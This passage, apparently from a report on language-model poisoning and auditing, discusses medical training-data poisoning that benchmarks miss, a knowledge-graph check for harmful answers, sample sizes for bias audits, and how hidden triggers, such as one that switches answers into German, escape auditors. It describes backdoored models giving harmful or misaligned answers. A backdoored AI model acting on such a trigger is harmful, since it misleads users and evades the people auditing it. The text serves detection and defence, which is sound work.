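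The false text replaced 0.001% of the training tokens, which would be 1 million tokens in a dataset of 100 billion. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful answers to adversarial prompts increased by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. A benchmark can miss this kind of damage if few of its questions concern the false claims. Another review, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, concludes that benchmark scores cannot be the main sign that a medical model is safe.

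Alber and colleagues also tested checking the model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links, for example between a drug and the disease it treats. A program flags medical claims that the graph does not support. The check caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. These figures imply a precision of about 80%, so roughly one in five flagged texts was harmless. The first review gives a precision of 81.3%, which does not quite fit the other two figures. Precision would be lower in a service where harmful answers are rarer than in the test.

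The check does not depend on finding the poison, so it can also catch mistakes that nobody planted. It suits medicine because the field has large databases of established facts. But it can wrongly flag a new finding that is not yet in the graph, and it would probably miss a one-sided answer made up of true claims. There is also no comparable database for contested political opinions.

### Audits by group, topic and language

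An audit for bias compares a model's behaviour across groups, topics and languages. For a comment classifier, the auditor measures how often the classifier flags harmless comments and misses abusive ones for each group. For decisions about people, the auditor can use the fairness measures described earlier. For a chatbot, the auditor can ask the same question in two dialects or languages, or swap the names of two brands, and count how often the model refuses, makes a mistake or takes a side. Comparing the results with those of an earlier version helps separate new biases from old ones.

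Small differences require many test cases. If the true rates in two groups are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of cases needed in each group is about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

If an auditor's test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference between two groups and an 80% chance of detecting a real one, it needs about 1,560 cases per group to distinguish a rate of 50% from 55%. Distinguishing 5% from 10% takes about 430 per group, because rates near zero vary less by chance. Distinguishing 50% from 52% takes about 9,800 per group.

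An auditor can reduce the work by asking each question in two dialects. If the model treats one dialect worse on 7.5% of the questions and the other worse on 2.5%, the gap is again 5 points, but about 310 pairs of questions are enough to detect it.

Auditing many groups further increases the number of cases needed. An auditor who makes 40 comparisons at the 5% level should expect about two false alarms even if the model has no bias. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, the auditor needs about 3,300 cases per group, instead of 1,560, to detect a difference between rates of 50% and 55%.

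### Why an auditor can miss the target

An auditor who does not know the attacker's target has to choose what to test. Combining 20 groups, 50 topics and 10 languages gives 10,000 cases, and testing each with 1,560 answers would take 15.6 million answers. Averaging over topics takes fewer answers but can hide the effect. If a model treats one group 5 points worse on only one of 50 equally common topics, the average gap is 0.1 points.

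A trigger makes the search even harder. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment, an auditor could have tested any number of prompts with the control names without ever getting an answer in German.

Auditors can start with subjects where an attacker has the most to gain, or where a few sources supply most of the training text. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining audits with methods that examine the model's internals. An auditor may not need the exact trigger, because in Clarke and colleagues' experiment with inoculation prompting, an instruction that only resembled the original still brought out some of the misaligned answers.
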